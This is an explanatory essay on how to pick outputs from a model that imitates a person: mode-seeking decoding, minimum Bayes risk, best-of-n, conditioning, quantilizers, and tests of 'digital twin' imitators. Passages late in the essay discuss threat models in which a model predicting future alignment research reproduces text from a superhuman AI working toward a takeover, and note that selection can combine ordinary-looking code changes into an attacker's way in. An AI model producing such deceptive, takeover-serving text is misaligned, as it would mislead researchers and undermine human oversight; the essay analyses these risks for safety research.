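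Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, but Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the search for the single most probable translation, which the field calls MAP decoding. They drew 1,000 translations of each test sentence from their own models. On average, the samples for a sentence together covered between 0.2% and 9.1% of the probability, depending on the languages. For between 41.5% and 87.3% of the sentences, no translation came up twice. When an empty translation appeared among the 1,000, it appeared about once. The samples matched human translations in length and vocabulary better than beam search output did. The models had learned a reasonable distribution, but it was so spread out that the most probable text was, in the paper's words, "essentially arbitrary".

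Researchers now call this the inadequacy of the mode. One explanation in the survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) is that the most probable texts are often not typical. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60, and 100 will almost certainly never occur. An essay likewise contains hundreds of small choices, and a text built from the researcher's favourite choice every time may not resemble anything the researcher has written.

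Yoshida and colleagues add that the mode can be bad even if the model is perfect, because training data contain a little junk. Suppose that a training example is one of ten useless texts with probability ε, and otherwise one of N good ones, all equally likely. A useless text is the mode if ε/10 is greater than (1 − ε)/N. For a short sentence with 20 good translations, ε must be above one third. For the abstract of a scientific paper, which they suppose has 2^100 good versions, ε need only be above 7.9 × 10^−30. One useless example in a trillion would be more than enough, though someone sampling from the model would almost never see a useless text.

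This would matter for an imitator trained on a researcher's files. If a few of the researcher's memos said only "see attached", that could be the most probable memo on any subject, because no real memo is repeated word for word.

Even in better models, the most probable response can still be empty. Yoshida and colleagues used an exact search to find the most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions in three versions of LLaMA-7B, a small language model by present standards. It was empty for 70.7% of instructions in the original version, and for 16% and 7.7% in two versions trained to follow instructions. The empty responses came mainly on open-ended requests, while the most probable response to a question with one factual answer was usually sensible. The later thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that when the most probable response from the instruction-trained versions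 isn't empty, it is usually good.

Yoshida and colleagues conclude that it is worth finding ways to make the mode usable. They searched for the most probable text of a given length from a translation model and a story-writing model, and the result was nearly always fluent and relevant if the length allowed a complete sentence. They could test only lengths up to 12 tokens. Fixing the length would not prevent other bad outputs, such as responses that repeat the prompt, which they found among the modes of the LLaMA models.

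### No score for the mode of a continuous quantity

Suppose an imitator has to forecast how long the researcher will take to reply to a message, measured on a continuous scale. Zero-one loss is useless here because every forecast has zero chance of naming the exact time and so loses 1.

Statisticians call a feature of a distribution elicitable if there is some penalty that a forecaster minimizes, on average, only by reporting that feature. Squared error is such a penalty for the mean. In 2014 Claudio Heinrich proved that the mode of a continuous quantity has no such penalty. His proof used distributions with a tall peak so narrow that no sample, however large, is certain to contain an observation near it. Real quantities seldom behave like that, but *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* proves the same result for smooth distributions with a single peak.

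The newer proof starts from two distributions of reply times that are almost flat between 0 and 10 hours, one with a slight bump at 2 hours and the other with a slight bump at 8. A working penalty must favour the forecast "2" under the first and "8" under the second. As both bumps are flattened, the two distributions become practically identical, so the average penalties for "2" and "8" must then be equal. The same argument applies to any two forecasts and to any interval that contains them both. The paper's conclusion is that the penalty cannot depend on the forecast at all, so it cannot reward a good one.

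A developer therefore can't train an imitator to report such a mode by minimizing an average penalty, and a tester can't use average penalties to decide which of two imitators reports it better.

A natural fix is to count a forecast as right if it falls within a small distance of the outcome. The best forecast is then the midpoint of the most probable interval of the corresponding width. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) shows that this midpoint approaches the mode as the interval shrinks. But a narrower interval contains fewer observations. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, tested this fix on a distribution with two peaks, drawing 10,000 observations in each of 1,000 trials. At the best width they tried, the estimate was closer to the true mode than to the other peak in only 447 trials. The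 test was hard because the true mode was only about 3% higher than the other peak, but few forecasters will have 10,000 answers from one person.

Another possible fix is to elicit other features of the distribution and calculate the mode from them. This works for the variance, which no penalty elicits directly. The researcher's earlier estimate that a project would take 1, 3, 6 or 24 months has a mean of 4.9 and a mean square of 67.9, so the variance is 67.9 − 4.9² = 43.9. Squared error can elicit both the mean and the mean square. Dearborn and Frongillo prove that no finite list of features is enough for the mode. They consider a distribution with more separate bumps than there are features on the list. It is always possible to move weight between the bumps so that every feature keeps its value but a different bump becomes the highest. The proof covers only features whose correctness can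 be checked with an average, as it can for means and medians. Without some such restriction, a single number could encode the whole distribution in its digits, and the mode could be calculated from that number.

These problems don't arise with discrete choices, because the most likely option has a probability above zero. Some forecasts will then be exactly right, and a forecaster who wants as many correct forecasts as possible has to report the mode. The mode is therefore a safe choice for multiple-choice surveys. Rounding a continuous quantity also makes it discrete, but the most likely option can depend on how it is rounded. The researcher's most likely estimate is 1 month if the options are whole months. If the options are "under 2 months", "2 to 6 months" and "longer", the most likely is "2 to 6 months", with a probability of 50%.

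Texts are also discrete, so in theory the most probable essay is the one that minimizes expected zero-one loss. In practice no imitator will reproduce a researcher's essay word for word, so every imitator will always get a loss of 1, just as it would when forecasting reply times.

### Choosing the answer closest to the rest

Defenders of a single answer can reply that it doesn't need to match the person's exact words. Someone who asks what the researcher thinks of a proposal wants the researcher's view, which can be worded in many ways. Minimum Bayes risk decoding applies this idea by returning the sample most similar, on average, to the others. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, follow earlier work in describing the result as a "consensus" translation.

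Suppose an imitator of the researcher writes five memos. Three argue for approach A in different words, one argues for B, and one is blank. Some measure of similarity in meaning gives these figures:

| | Memo 1 (A) | Memo 2 (A) | Memo 3 (A) | Memo 4 (B) | Memo 5 (blank) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo 1 (A) | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Memo 2 (A) | 0.9 | – | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.48 |
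| Memo 3 (A) | 0.8 | 0.7 | – | 0.3 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Memo 4 (B) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – | 0 | 0.23 |
| Memo 5 (blank) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The program returns memo 1. A search for the most probable text might have returned the blank one. Counting exact repeats would not have helped, since all five texts differ. Eikema and Aziz point out that searching for the mode is the special case in which only an exact match counts as similar. With a graded measure of similarity, the program returns a central answer.

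In translation, minimum Bayes risk decoding works about as well as beam search and avoids some of beam search's worst failures. Eikema and Aziz scored translations by METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human version. Averaged over six language directions, a single sample scored 22.4, beam search 28.6, and minimum Bayes risk decoding with 30 samples 28.8. Müller and Sennrich added examples to their training data in which the source sentence was copied instead of translated. When about 10% of the examples were copies, beam search left about half of the test sentences untranslated, while minimum Bayes risk decoding left fewer than 10% untranslated. They also found that biases in the similarity measure carry over to the output, so a measure that gives short translations higher scores leads to short translations. An imitator built this way might therefore sound partly like the researcher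 and partly like whatever scores well on the measure.

Tomov and colleagues calculate an answer that can differ from every sample. They turn each response into a simpler object, such as a number or a set of items, and find the object with the smallest average distance to them all. For a question with several correct answers, the result contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples. With 20 samples from Gemma 3 4B, these lists had 0.73 missing or wrong items on average, against 0.89 for beam search. The gains were largest where the samples disagreed most. On questions with a single answer, the method gained little or nothing over beam search because it returns the mode.

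These experiments measured correctness, and an answer can be more correct without being more like the person. Suppose the researcher always raises two of three objections to a proposal, choosing each pair equally often. Each objection then appears in two thirds of the samples, so the combined list contains all three, even though the researcher never raises all three together. A user preparing for objections may prefer that list to any the researcher would give, but it is a poor prediction of what the researcher would say.

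Even without combining samples, minimum Bayes risk decoding can choose a compromise. In *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025) give the example of a customer-service model instructed to send either repair steps or a draft warranty email, but not both. One of its samples mixed the two, and the standard method chose that sample because it somewhat resembled all the others. They then built 3,000 sets of responses that differed in form, emotion or purpose. The chosen response was also the most central among responses of its own kind in 36.3% of cases with one common similarity measure and 48.3% with another.

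Their most direct remedy is to group the samples by kind and return the most central member of the largest group. This combines the mode with the central answer, and it raised those two figures by 37 and 28 percentage points on their own data. Results on general instruction-following tests were less consistent. On one, the share of responses that an AI judge preferred to a rival model's rose only from 96.5% to 97.0%. The result also depends on where someone draws the boundaries between groups, as it does for any mode of grouped texts.

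Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, prove how close the method comes to the best possible choice. They measure quality by average similarity to what people would produce, on a scale from 0 to 1. With n samples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen output falls short of the best one by at most

3√(ln(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d ln d) + 2W.

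The first term shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. In the second term, d is the number of dimensions in the numerical representation that the similarity measure uses. W is the Wasserstein distance between the human distribution and the model's, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

The bound is weak in practice. The shortfall can never exceed 1, but for a representation with 768 dimensions, a common size, the second term alone exceeds 1 until n reaches about 2,600. The proof also assumes a kind of similarity measure that excludes several of the best ones for translation. The bound's last term is more informative because it does not depend on n. If the imitator's distribution differs from the researcher's, the bound includes that error however many samples the program draws.

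Minimum Bayes risk decoding needs a good imitation of the whole distribution before it can pick a single answer. If the imitator has lost its variety, its samples will agree with one another whether or not the researcher being imitated would agree with them. For multiple-choice questions and ratings, a developer can avoid this requirement by training a model to predict the mode or the mean directly. For memos, proofs and research plans, developers need the same kind of training whether they want the most likely answer or faithful samples, and the two goals differ only in how the trained model is used.

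For someone looking for research ideas, a more serious drawback is that the method rejects D, the approach worth 10. With the distances used earlier, which made B the central answer, D comes last, at an average distance of 0.90. Like the blank memo, D is rejected because it is unlike everything else the researcher would say.

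## The case for the best output the person could produce

An imitator that aims for the best output would look for D instead of rejecting it. The case for this aim is that a bad research idea does little harm if someone catches it early, while an idea that works can be worth more than all the others together.

### One outstanding idea or a hundred good ones

People who study innovation in companies have made the same argument. In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) observe that most organizations would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 merely good ones. A factory manager would prefer 100 merely good units, because bad units have to be scrapped.

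They build on a 2001 model by Dahan and Mendelson, who treated invention as random draws from a distribution of quality, followed by a choice among the results. The quality of the best idea then depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, how much their quality varies, and how well the people choosing can tell good from bad.

Girotra and colleagues work with a family of distributions that has a scale σ, which measures spread, and a shape ξ, which measures how heavy the upper tail is. If the quality of one idea follows a distribution in this family, so does the quality of the best of n ideas. From their formulas, the best of n ideas beats a single idea on average by

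σ Γ(1 − ξ) (n^ξ − 1)/ξ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When ξ is 0, this becomes σ ln n. The table gives the gain in units of σ:

| Upper tail | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality has a ceiling (ξ = −0.25) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Thin tail (ξ = 0) | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Heavy tail (ξ = 0.25) | 3.8 | 10.6 | 22.7 |

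Continuing to draw research ideas is worthwhile if their quality has a heavy tail, but if their quality has a ceiling, most of the benefit comes from the first few draws.

Dahan and Mendelson weighed such gains against the cost of testing each idea. With a thin tail, the nth idea adds about σ/n, so testing is worthwhile until σ/n falls to the cost of one test. If σ is worth 50 hours of an expert's time and each test takes one hour, the expert should test 50 ideas. If each test took only six minutes, the expert should test 500, still 50 hours in total. An imitator can produce ideas quickly, so the time needed to check them would usually set the limit.

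Girotra and colleagues tested their theory on 44 students at the University of Pennsylvania, who invented sports or dormitory products for other students. Every student worked both in a "team", where four people worked together for 30 minutes, and in a "hybrid" group, where four people worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. The students produced 443 ideas. A panel of 41 business students rated the commercial value of the ideas from 1 to 10, and 88 college students rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

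| | Hybrid | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.5 | 11.8 |
| Business value, average idea | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Business value, five best ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Purchase intent, average idea | 4.93 | 4.58 |
| Purchase intent, five best ideas | 6.20 | 5.30 |

The hybrid groups' ideas scored 0.27 points higher in business value on average, but their five best ideas scored 0.85 points higher, although both kinds of group were poor at identifying their best ideas. Comparing only the averages would have missed most of the hybrid groups' advantage among the best ideas. The experiment provides less evidence about variety, because the spread in quality did not differ reliably between the two kinds of group.

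Ideas that built on the previous idea were no better than the rest. This gives some reason to sample one imitated researcher many times independently instead of having several imitated researchers talk to one another. The quality of ideas also varied greatly between students, so the choice of whom to imitate could matter as much as the number of samples. But spending half an hour inventing dormitory products is very different from alignment research, where an idea may take months to develop and a wrong one can do harm if people believe it.

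### Drawing several and keeping the best

Best-of-n applies the innovation model directly. Suppose the selector is perfect, meaning that it always picks the most valuable output it sees, which real selectors may not. Ten draws from the researcher all miss D with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, so they contain D 65% of the time. When D is missing, the selector can nearly always fall back on B. The average worth of the selected approach is

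10 × 0.651 + 3 × 0.343 + 2 × 0.006 = 7.6,

compared with 2.9 for a faithful draw.

| Draws | Chance of D | Average worth | Most it can move from the person (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 19% | 3.9 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 41% | 5.8 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 65% | 7.6 | 1.40 |
| 30 | 96% | 9.7 | 2.43 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | 3.62 |

The last column is a limit on the reverse KL divergence. To derive it, rank everything the researcher might produce by worth, and let u be the share of the researcher's outputs that a given output beats. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability u^n. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n u^(n−1), the derivative of u^n. The divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the selected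 outputs:

ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. This assumes that no two outputs are worth exactly the same. Ties can only lower the figure, and in the four-approach example it is 1.24 nats for ten draws, against a limit of 1.40.

A simpler limit is that best-of-n can make any single output at most n times as likely as it is in one draw, however bad the selector is. This is because it can return an output only if one of the n draws produced it. An output that the imitator produces once in a million draws can come out of best-of-10 at most once in 100,000 runs.

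The method needs some variety to select from. A very good imitator might be nearly certain that the researcher will propose A, so ten draws would probably all be A. A developer could then vary the circumstances, for example by changing the order of the options or what the researcher had just been reading. People often miss a good plan because it didn't occur to them that day, rather than because they considered and rejected it.

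### Conditioning on good work

A developer can ask for a better answer instead of sampling many. Hubinger and colleagues recommend describing a situation in which people's research would be better and having the model predict what they would write there. In probability terms, the developer conditions on evidence of quality.

Suppose the developer asks for a proposal that one of the researcher's colleagues praised. The colleague would praise D 90% of the time, B 30%, A 20% and C 10%. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each approach is its old probability times its chance of praise, divided by the overall chance of praise, which is 28%. The probability of D rises from 10% to 32%, and the average worth rises from 2.9 to 4.8. If a second colleague with the same tastes independently praised the proposal too, D would rise to 64% and the average worth to 7.3, close to the figure for best-of-10.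 Both colleagues would praise about one proposal in eight, so no approach becomes more than about eight times as likely as before.

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* says that conditioning sorts outcomes by likelihood rather than by how good they are, so the model doesn't search for the most extreme way to meet a description. If someone asks a predictive model for a situation with a lot of paperclips, the model describes a person buying them from a store. This is a reason to think conditioning is safer than maximization, but it also means the model returns ordinary examples of praised work rather than the best ones.

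The developer is also limited to conditioning on things the model could observe. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a document the model predicts may claim to solve a problem without solving it. Their example is a book called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", a title that would suit either a real textbook or an April Fools' post. They suggest adding conditions that a joke would not meet, such as the book still being online on other days, other people having published detailed technical analyses of it, and alignment researchers having cryptographically signed statements that its solution is valid.

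A developer could also ask what the researcher will write decades from now, assuming that research will have advanced. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be very powerful, but their best guess was that the models of the time described an imaginary present instead of predicting the future. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the present even when they asked for a text from a later date. A successful prediction would also go beyond what the researcher could write now, since it would include ideas that nobody has had yet.

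### Choosing at random from the top

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a method that sets the amount of selection in advance. Her "quantilizer" ranks the outputs a person might produce by expected value, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how likely the person is to produce each. When q = 1, it samples outputs exactly as the person would produce them, and as q approaches 0, it picks the best output the person might produce. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, describes a quantilizer based on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

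For the researcher, the top half consists of D, B and a quarter of A's probability. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 therefore returns D 20% of the time, B 60% and A 20%, for an average worth of 4.2. With q = 0.25 the average is 5.8, and with q = 0.1 the quantilizer always returns D.

The attraction of the method is a guarantee about harms that nobody has listed. A quantilizer never gives an output more than 1/q times the person's own probability. Write p(a) for the person's probability of output a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's, and c(a) for the harm the output does, which is never negative. Then

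Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a faithful draw, which is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. MIRI gives the example of an AI system with the goal of reducing cancer rates, which might do so by making people die of something else first. If people almost never propose such a plan, a quantilizer will seldom choose it, however well it scores.

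Taylor also proved that no other method gets more expected worth under the same guarantee. If a method made some output more than 1/q times as likely as the person would, it would break the guarantee whenever all the harm came from that output. The probability of each output a is therefore capped at p(a)/q. To get the most expected worth, a method must give the best output as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does. Best-of-10 also makes no output more than ten times as likely as the person would, but it yields 7.6 in the example where the quantilizer yields 10.

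The guarantee is relative to the person, so if their ordinary outputs carry a high expected harm, the limit of ten times that is higher still. MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave badly when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. A result proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) helps explain why. If the score used for ranking leaves out effects that are very good for some outputs and very bad for others, these may cancel out on average for the person, but a quantilizer could keep the bad outputs and drop the good ones. When the omitted effects can be arbitrarily large in either direction, only faithful imitation still has a guarantee.

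Carey also tested the method on people's play in three simulated tasks, each with a score that did not quite match the real goal. In one, the goal was to keep a hopping robot upright and moving forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. Each quantilizer learned from the top fraction of the recorded games. Programs that maximized the score made the robot lean forward and fall over. They did badly at the real goal in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them each time.

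Quantilizers did not do so well against plain imitation. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer was much better than imitation at controlling the hopping robot, but larger values of q gained little there, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of these was a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The guarantee limits harm but does not ensure improvement, and a small q leaves little data to learn from, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

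### What selection hides about the person

None of these methods suits a user who wants to know what the person would say. Best-of-10 returns D 65% of the time, though the researcher would propose it only 10% of the time, and returns C about once in ten million attempts. Anyone who read only the selected proposals would conclude that the researcher strongly favours D.

The two directions of KL divergence show this well. For best-of-10 in the example, the reverse divergence is only 1.24 nats, because everything the selector returns is something the researcher might propose. The forward divergence, which penalizes giving too little probability to things the researcher does propose, is 4.35 nats, almost three times the figure for the overconfident imitator that gave A 97%. Likelihood training minimizes forward divergence, so by that standard applying best-of-10 to a perfect imitator makes it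 very bad.

A developer who uses best-of-n can avoid most of this problem by keeping the discarded draws. All ten draws together are a fair sample of the researcher's views, and the selected one is a suggestion. A model trained only on selected outputs, or conditioned on praise, provides no such record.

Selection also weakens the safety argument for imitation, which relied on the imitator being hard to tell apart from the person. Someone who knew both distributions could distinguish a selected answer from a faithful draw about 80% of the time. A weaker argument remains, because selection can make any given output at most n times as likely as it would be in a faithful draw, but this is reassuring only while n is small.

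### When the person would almost never succeed

The researcher would solve some problems only once in a very large number of attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is one in 32, you need 73 draws for a 90% chance of at least one solution. If it is one in a million, you need about 2.3 million. People who discuss this problem often count selection in bits, where each bit halves the share of outputs that survive, so one in 32 is 5 bits and one in a million is about 20.

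With 2.3 million draws, the limit on each output allows something the researcher would do once in a billion attempts to appear up to 0.23% of the time. The imitator's own errors are a more likely problem. Suppose one output in a thousand is a mistake the researcher would never make, and one in a thousand of those mistakes looks like a solution. False solutions would then make up one output in a million, as many as real ones. If the researcher would instead succeed one time in ten, real solutions would outnumber false ones by 100,000 to one. Extreme selection therefore depends on the part of the distribution that the imitator has learned least about.

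The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a broader version of this argument about proposals to have a model predict alignment research. He sees a lot to like in them, since imitated researchers should do no worse than the real ones would have and can work faster. But he thinks imitation can supply only a limited number of bits, so it helps mainly when people are already close to a solution.

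Suppose someone asks a model for a post that Wentworth will write in 2050. The post will contain nothing new unless the model predicts far beyond its training data. But if its predictions are good, they may include an AI takeover by then. The model would then produce what a superhuman AI would write while pretending to be Wentworth, and that text might be designed to help bring about the takeover. Nobody knows how much further a model could predict than a new post requires before this happens.

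Conditioning on a world without a takeover might not help. If the model assigns a one-in-32 chance to humanity avoiding one, the condition carries 5 bits of information, and the worlds that meet it may be fairly ordinary. If the model assigns a one-in-a-million chance, most of the worlds that meet the condition could be ones in which something equally improbable happened, such as an asteroid strike, and very few would contain researchers working in peace for decades.

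Hubinger and colleagues see a similar danger in asking for a solution to alignment written today. Such a solution would be so unlikely that the model might infer that a malign superintelligence had fooled everyone. But they add that the model might instead infer that alignment research was further along, which would limit how strange its explanation had to be. Developers could also remove from the training data the information that makes a solution seem implausible, provided the model doesn't learn to predict the removal.

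In a short comment, Carey applies the quantilizer guarantee to prompting. A prompted model resembles a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would have written that prompt. This probability is tiny for a long or unusual prompt, so 1/q is huge and the guarantee is very weak.

One reply to Wentworth is that a small probability need not be dangerous in itself. Suppose a prompt specifies whether it rained on each of 20 days, each with a 50% chance of rain. The chance of that exact pattern is about one in a million, the same 20 bits as before, but the model needs no strange explanation for it. The danger depends on which explanations the condition makes more likely. A request for weather is harmless, but a request for a breakthrough favours anything that could produce text that looks like one. Even a weather pattern might lead the model to suspect that something was controlling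 it, if someone had chosen the pattern for its useful consequences.

Another reply proposes many short predictions in place of one long one. The model would predict the same day of the researcher's work over and over, each time with the researcher's notes from all previous rounds available. It would never have to predict 2050, and the developers could sometimes ask the real researcher the same question to check whether the predictions were still accurate. Wentworth himself thinks if very capable models arrived suddenly, asking them for alignment research would be the best plan available. He would start with the near future and read each result before going further.

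### Keeping selection modest

Defenders of the best output can accept most of this and still recommend best-of-10 or best-of-100. If the researcher would find the right approach once in ten or once in a hundred attempts, sampling that many outputs and picking the best will probably find it too, and the imitator will have produced the chosen output without pressure to score well. This also avoids the outright maximization that Christiano accepted only as a fallback.

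*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that quantilizers don't make generative models much more useful for alignment, and that the approach is probably less capable than using a bigger model trained for longer. A reply to it says that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't start from imitation, in cases where the imitated behaviour is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. According to the reply, they were never meant to make generative models safer. It also suggests training a second model on the selected outputs to avoid repeated sampling.

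A developer might try to solve harder problems by drawing several outputs at each step and selecting a good one. Suppose a project has six steps, and the researcher would get each one right one time in ten. The researcher would complete the whole project once in a million attempts. But if a selector could recognize a good step, the project would take ten draws per step on average, or 60 in all, and each step would be well within the researcher's range.

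But the complete project would still be one that the researcher would produce once in a million attempts. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions, which can happen because the increases in likelihood multiply. If each step can become ten times as likely, a particular sequence of six steps can become a million times as likely. This matters little if the only danger is a single bad step, but a great deal if the harm comes from a combination, as when six changes to a program each look ordinary but together give an attacker a way in.

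## What tests of simulated people reward, and what they have found

Researchers usually test an imitator by comparing its answers with the person's. They report the result as accuracy, correlation or "fidelity", and each measure suits a different target. A perfect faithful imitator of the researcher with four approaches would match the researcher's next proposal only 30% of the time. A low score can therefore mean that the imitator is poor or that the test suits a different aim.

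### Nineteen studies of digital twins

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest tests. It reports 19 preregistered studies of people from the Twin-2K-500 panel and their digital twins. Each twin was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1, prompted with one person's answers to 500 earlier questions. The people and twins answered the same questions on 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to share a news article or apply for a job.

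Accuracy in this study is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for answers picked at random from the scale. The panel members' own consistency, measured on other questions, was 0.817.

An imitator that returns the median minimizes the average distance from the person's answer. Suppose that answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imitator that draws from this same distribution misses by a third on average and scores 0.67. One that always answers 0.5 misses by a quarter on average and scores 0.75, although it has learned nothing about how the person's answers vary.

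Information about the individual also raises the score very little. Twins built from 14 demographic facts, such as age and income, scored 0.746. The same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, according to the summary of the study in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026). Twins built from the 500 answers therefore scored 0.014 higher than the model with no information.

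Peng and colleagues also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. It averaged 0.197 and was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. Personal detail affected correlation much more than accuracy. On a question about lacking control, replacing the demographic facts with the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.89 to 0.91. But correlation does not depend on the overall level of the answers, so twins that all answered two points too high could still correlate perfectly with their people. Central answers also score higher on correlation than answers drawn at random from what each person might plausibly say, in proportion to how likely each answer is.

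This helps explain the study's result on temperature. The twins normally ran at 0.7 but did best at 0, where they had the highest correlation of any set-up and tied for the best accuracy. Removing chance variation from the twins' answers improves both measures, however much the people themselves vary. The result is a good reason to use temperature 0 when you want one answer per person, but it doesn't show that people are as consistent as their twins are at that setting.

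Other measures in the study compare whole groups, and a faithful imitator would do best on these. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their averages were off by 0.35 standard deviations. Yet an imitator could pass such tests without resembling anyone in particular. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling simulated answers among the twins would not change the group's distribution. Conversely, twins can put people in the right order while all answering too high. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with the same panel, they found that twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which people differed from the average.

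None of these measures rewards the best output. The twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly and to behave more rationally than the people they imitated, and both count as errors in a test of likeness. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as copies. This is mildly encouraging for someone who wants good research ideas, although the twins' ratings of an idea's creativity did not correlate significantly with people's ratings.

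### Dividing by a person's own consistency

People do not always repeat their own answers, so it seems unfair to expect an imitator to match all of them. Many studies therefore use test-retest normalization, which divides the imitator's accuracy by how accurately the person's first answers predict their second. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that Park and colleagues' interview-based imitators reached 83% of participants' own consistency on the General Social Survey, compared with 74% for imitators that were given only demographic facts. Imitators given both the interview and earlier survey answers reached 86%. The normalized figures were lower for a personality questionnaire (80%) and for games played for money (66%). Normalization raised the accuracy of the original twins in the Twin-2K-500 dataset from 72% to 88%.

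Normalization does not remove any of the credit an imitator gets for easy matches. The third column below shows the normalized figures for the mega-study. The last column instead shows how much of the gap between random answers and human consistency each imitator closed.

| Imitator | Accuracy | Divided by 0.817 | Distance covered from random answers to 0.817 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record of the person | 0.748 | 92% | 63% |
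| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 91% | 62% |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 90% | 56% |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 77% | 0% |

These figures are rough because the 0.817 comes from different questions, but "92% of human consistency" seems much less impressive when random answers score 77%.

A normalized score can also exceed 100%. A person's second answer is roughly a faithful draw from their own distribution, so a perfect faithful imitator would score 100%. But an imitator that always proposed approach A would score 133% on our researcher (40% divided by 30%). For Park and colleagues' participants on the General Social Survey, an imitator that always gave each person's most likely answer could score up to 112%. A score of 100% could therefore come from an imitator that varies exactly as the person does or from one that picks the most likely answer fairly well.

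Correlations are just as hard to compare between studies. Park and colleagues calculated theirs across questions for each participant, while the mega-study calculated them across participants for each question. An imitator can raise the first kind of correlation by predicting which things almost everyone rates higher than others, but the second kind depends on predicting how people differ.

Even studies that calculate correlation in the same way can get very different results. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 members of a long-running German household panel and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. Their best accuracy, 78.8%, was not far above the mega-study's, but their best correlation, 0.59, was three times as high. The panel covers subjects such as jobs, families and household equipment, so a person's other answers may often reveal the held-back one. Making the models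 reason before answering raised the correlation without changing accuracy.

### The typical answer and the actual person

The European Social Survey study from November 2026 shows most clearly how a measure can favour one target. Suchecki and Florès took 500 people from each of 28 countries and gave a model each person's country, 21 statements about personal values, and nine facts such as age, health and how well they could live on their income. The model then answered 15 questions as that person, on subjects like trust, immigration and religion. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 0 and GPT-5-mini at its fixed temperature of 1.

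Suchecki and Florès used regression on the survey's real answers to estimate the typical answer for people with each profile, always leaving out the person they were predicting. On average, the profiles explained 0.192 of the variance in human answers. By the earlier derivation, a perfect estimate of the typical answer should therefore correlate with the person's real answer at √0.192, or about 0.44, and their regression reached 0.436. An answer drawn at random from everyone with the same profile should correlate at only 0.19.

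A perfect imitator of the person, as opposed to the profile, would do much better. The survey asked each person only once, so nobody knows how much better, but Suchecki and Florès consider what would follow if 70% of the variance in answers came from lasting differences between people. With that assumption for the first two rows, the possible scores compare as follows:

| Imitator | Correlation with the person's answer |
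|---|---|
| Perfect central answer for the person | 0.84 |
| Faithful draw from the person's own distribution | 0.70 |
| Perfect typical answer for the profile | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.26 |
| Faithful draw from people with the profile | 0.19 |

Measured by correlation with individuals, both models beat a system that perfectly reproduced the variety of opinion among people of every type. A polling firm that chose its imitator this way would reject the system that served it best. The scores are also better than they look, since no imitator with this information could be expected to score much above 0.44. But they are only about 60% of that level, and an imitator would need more information about the person to reach 0.70, because no change in sampling could raise its score that far.

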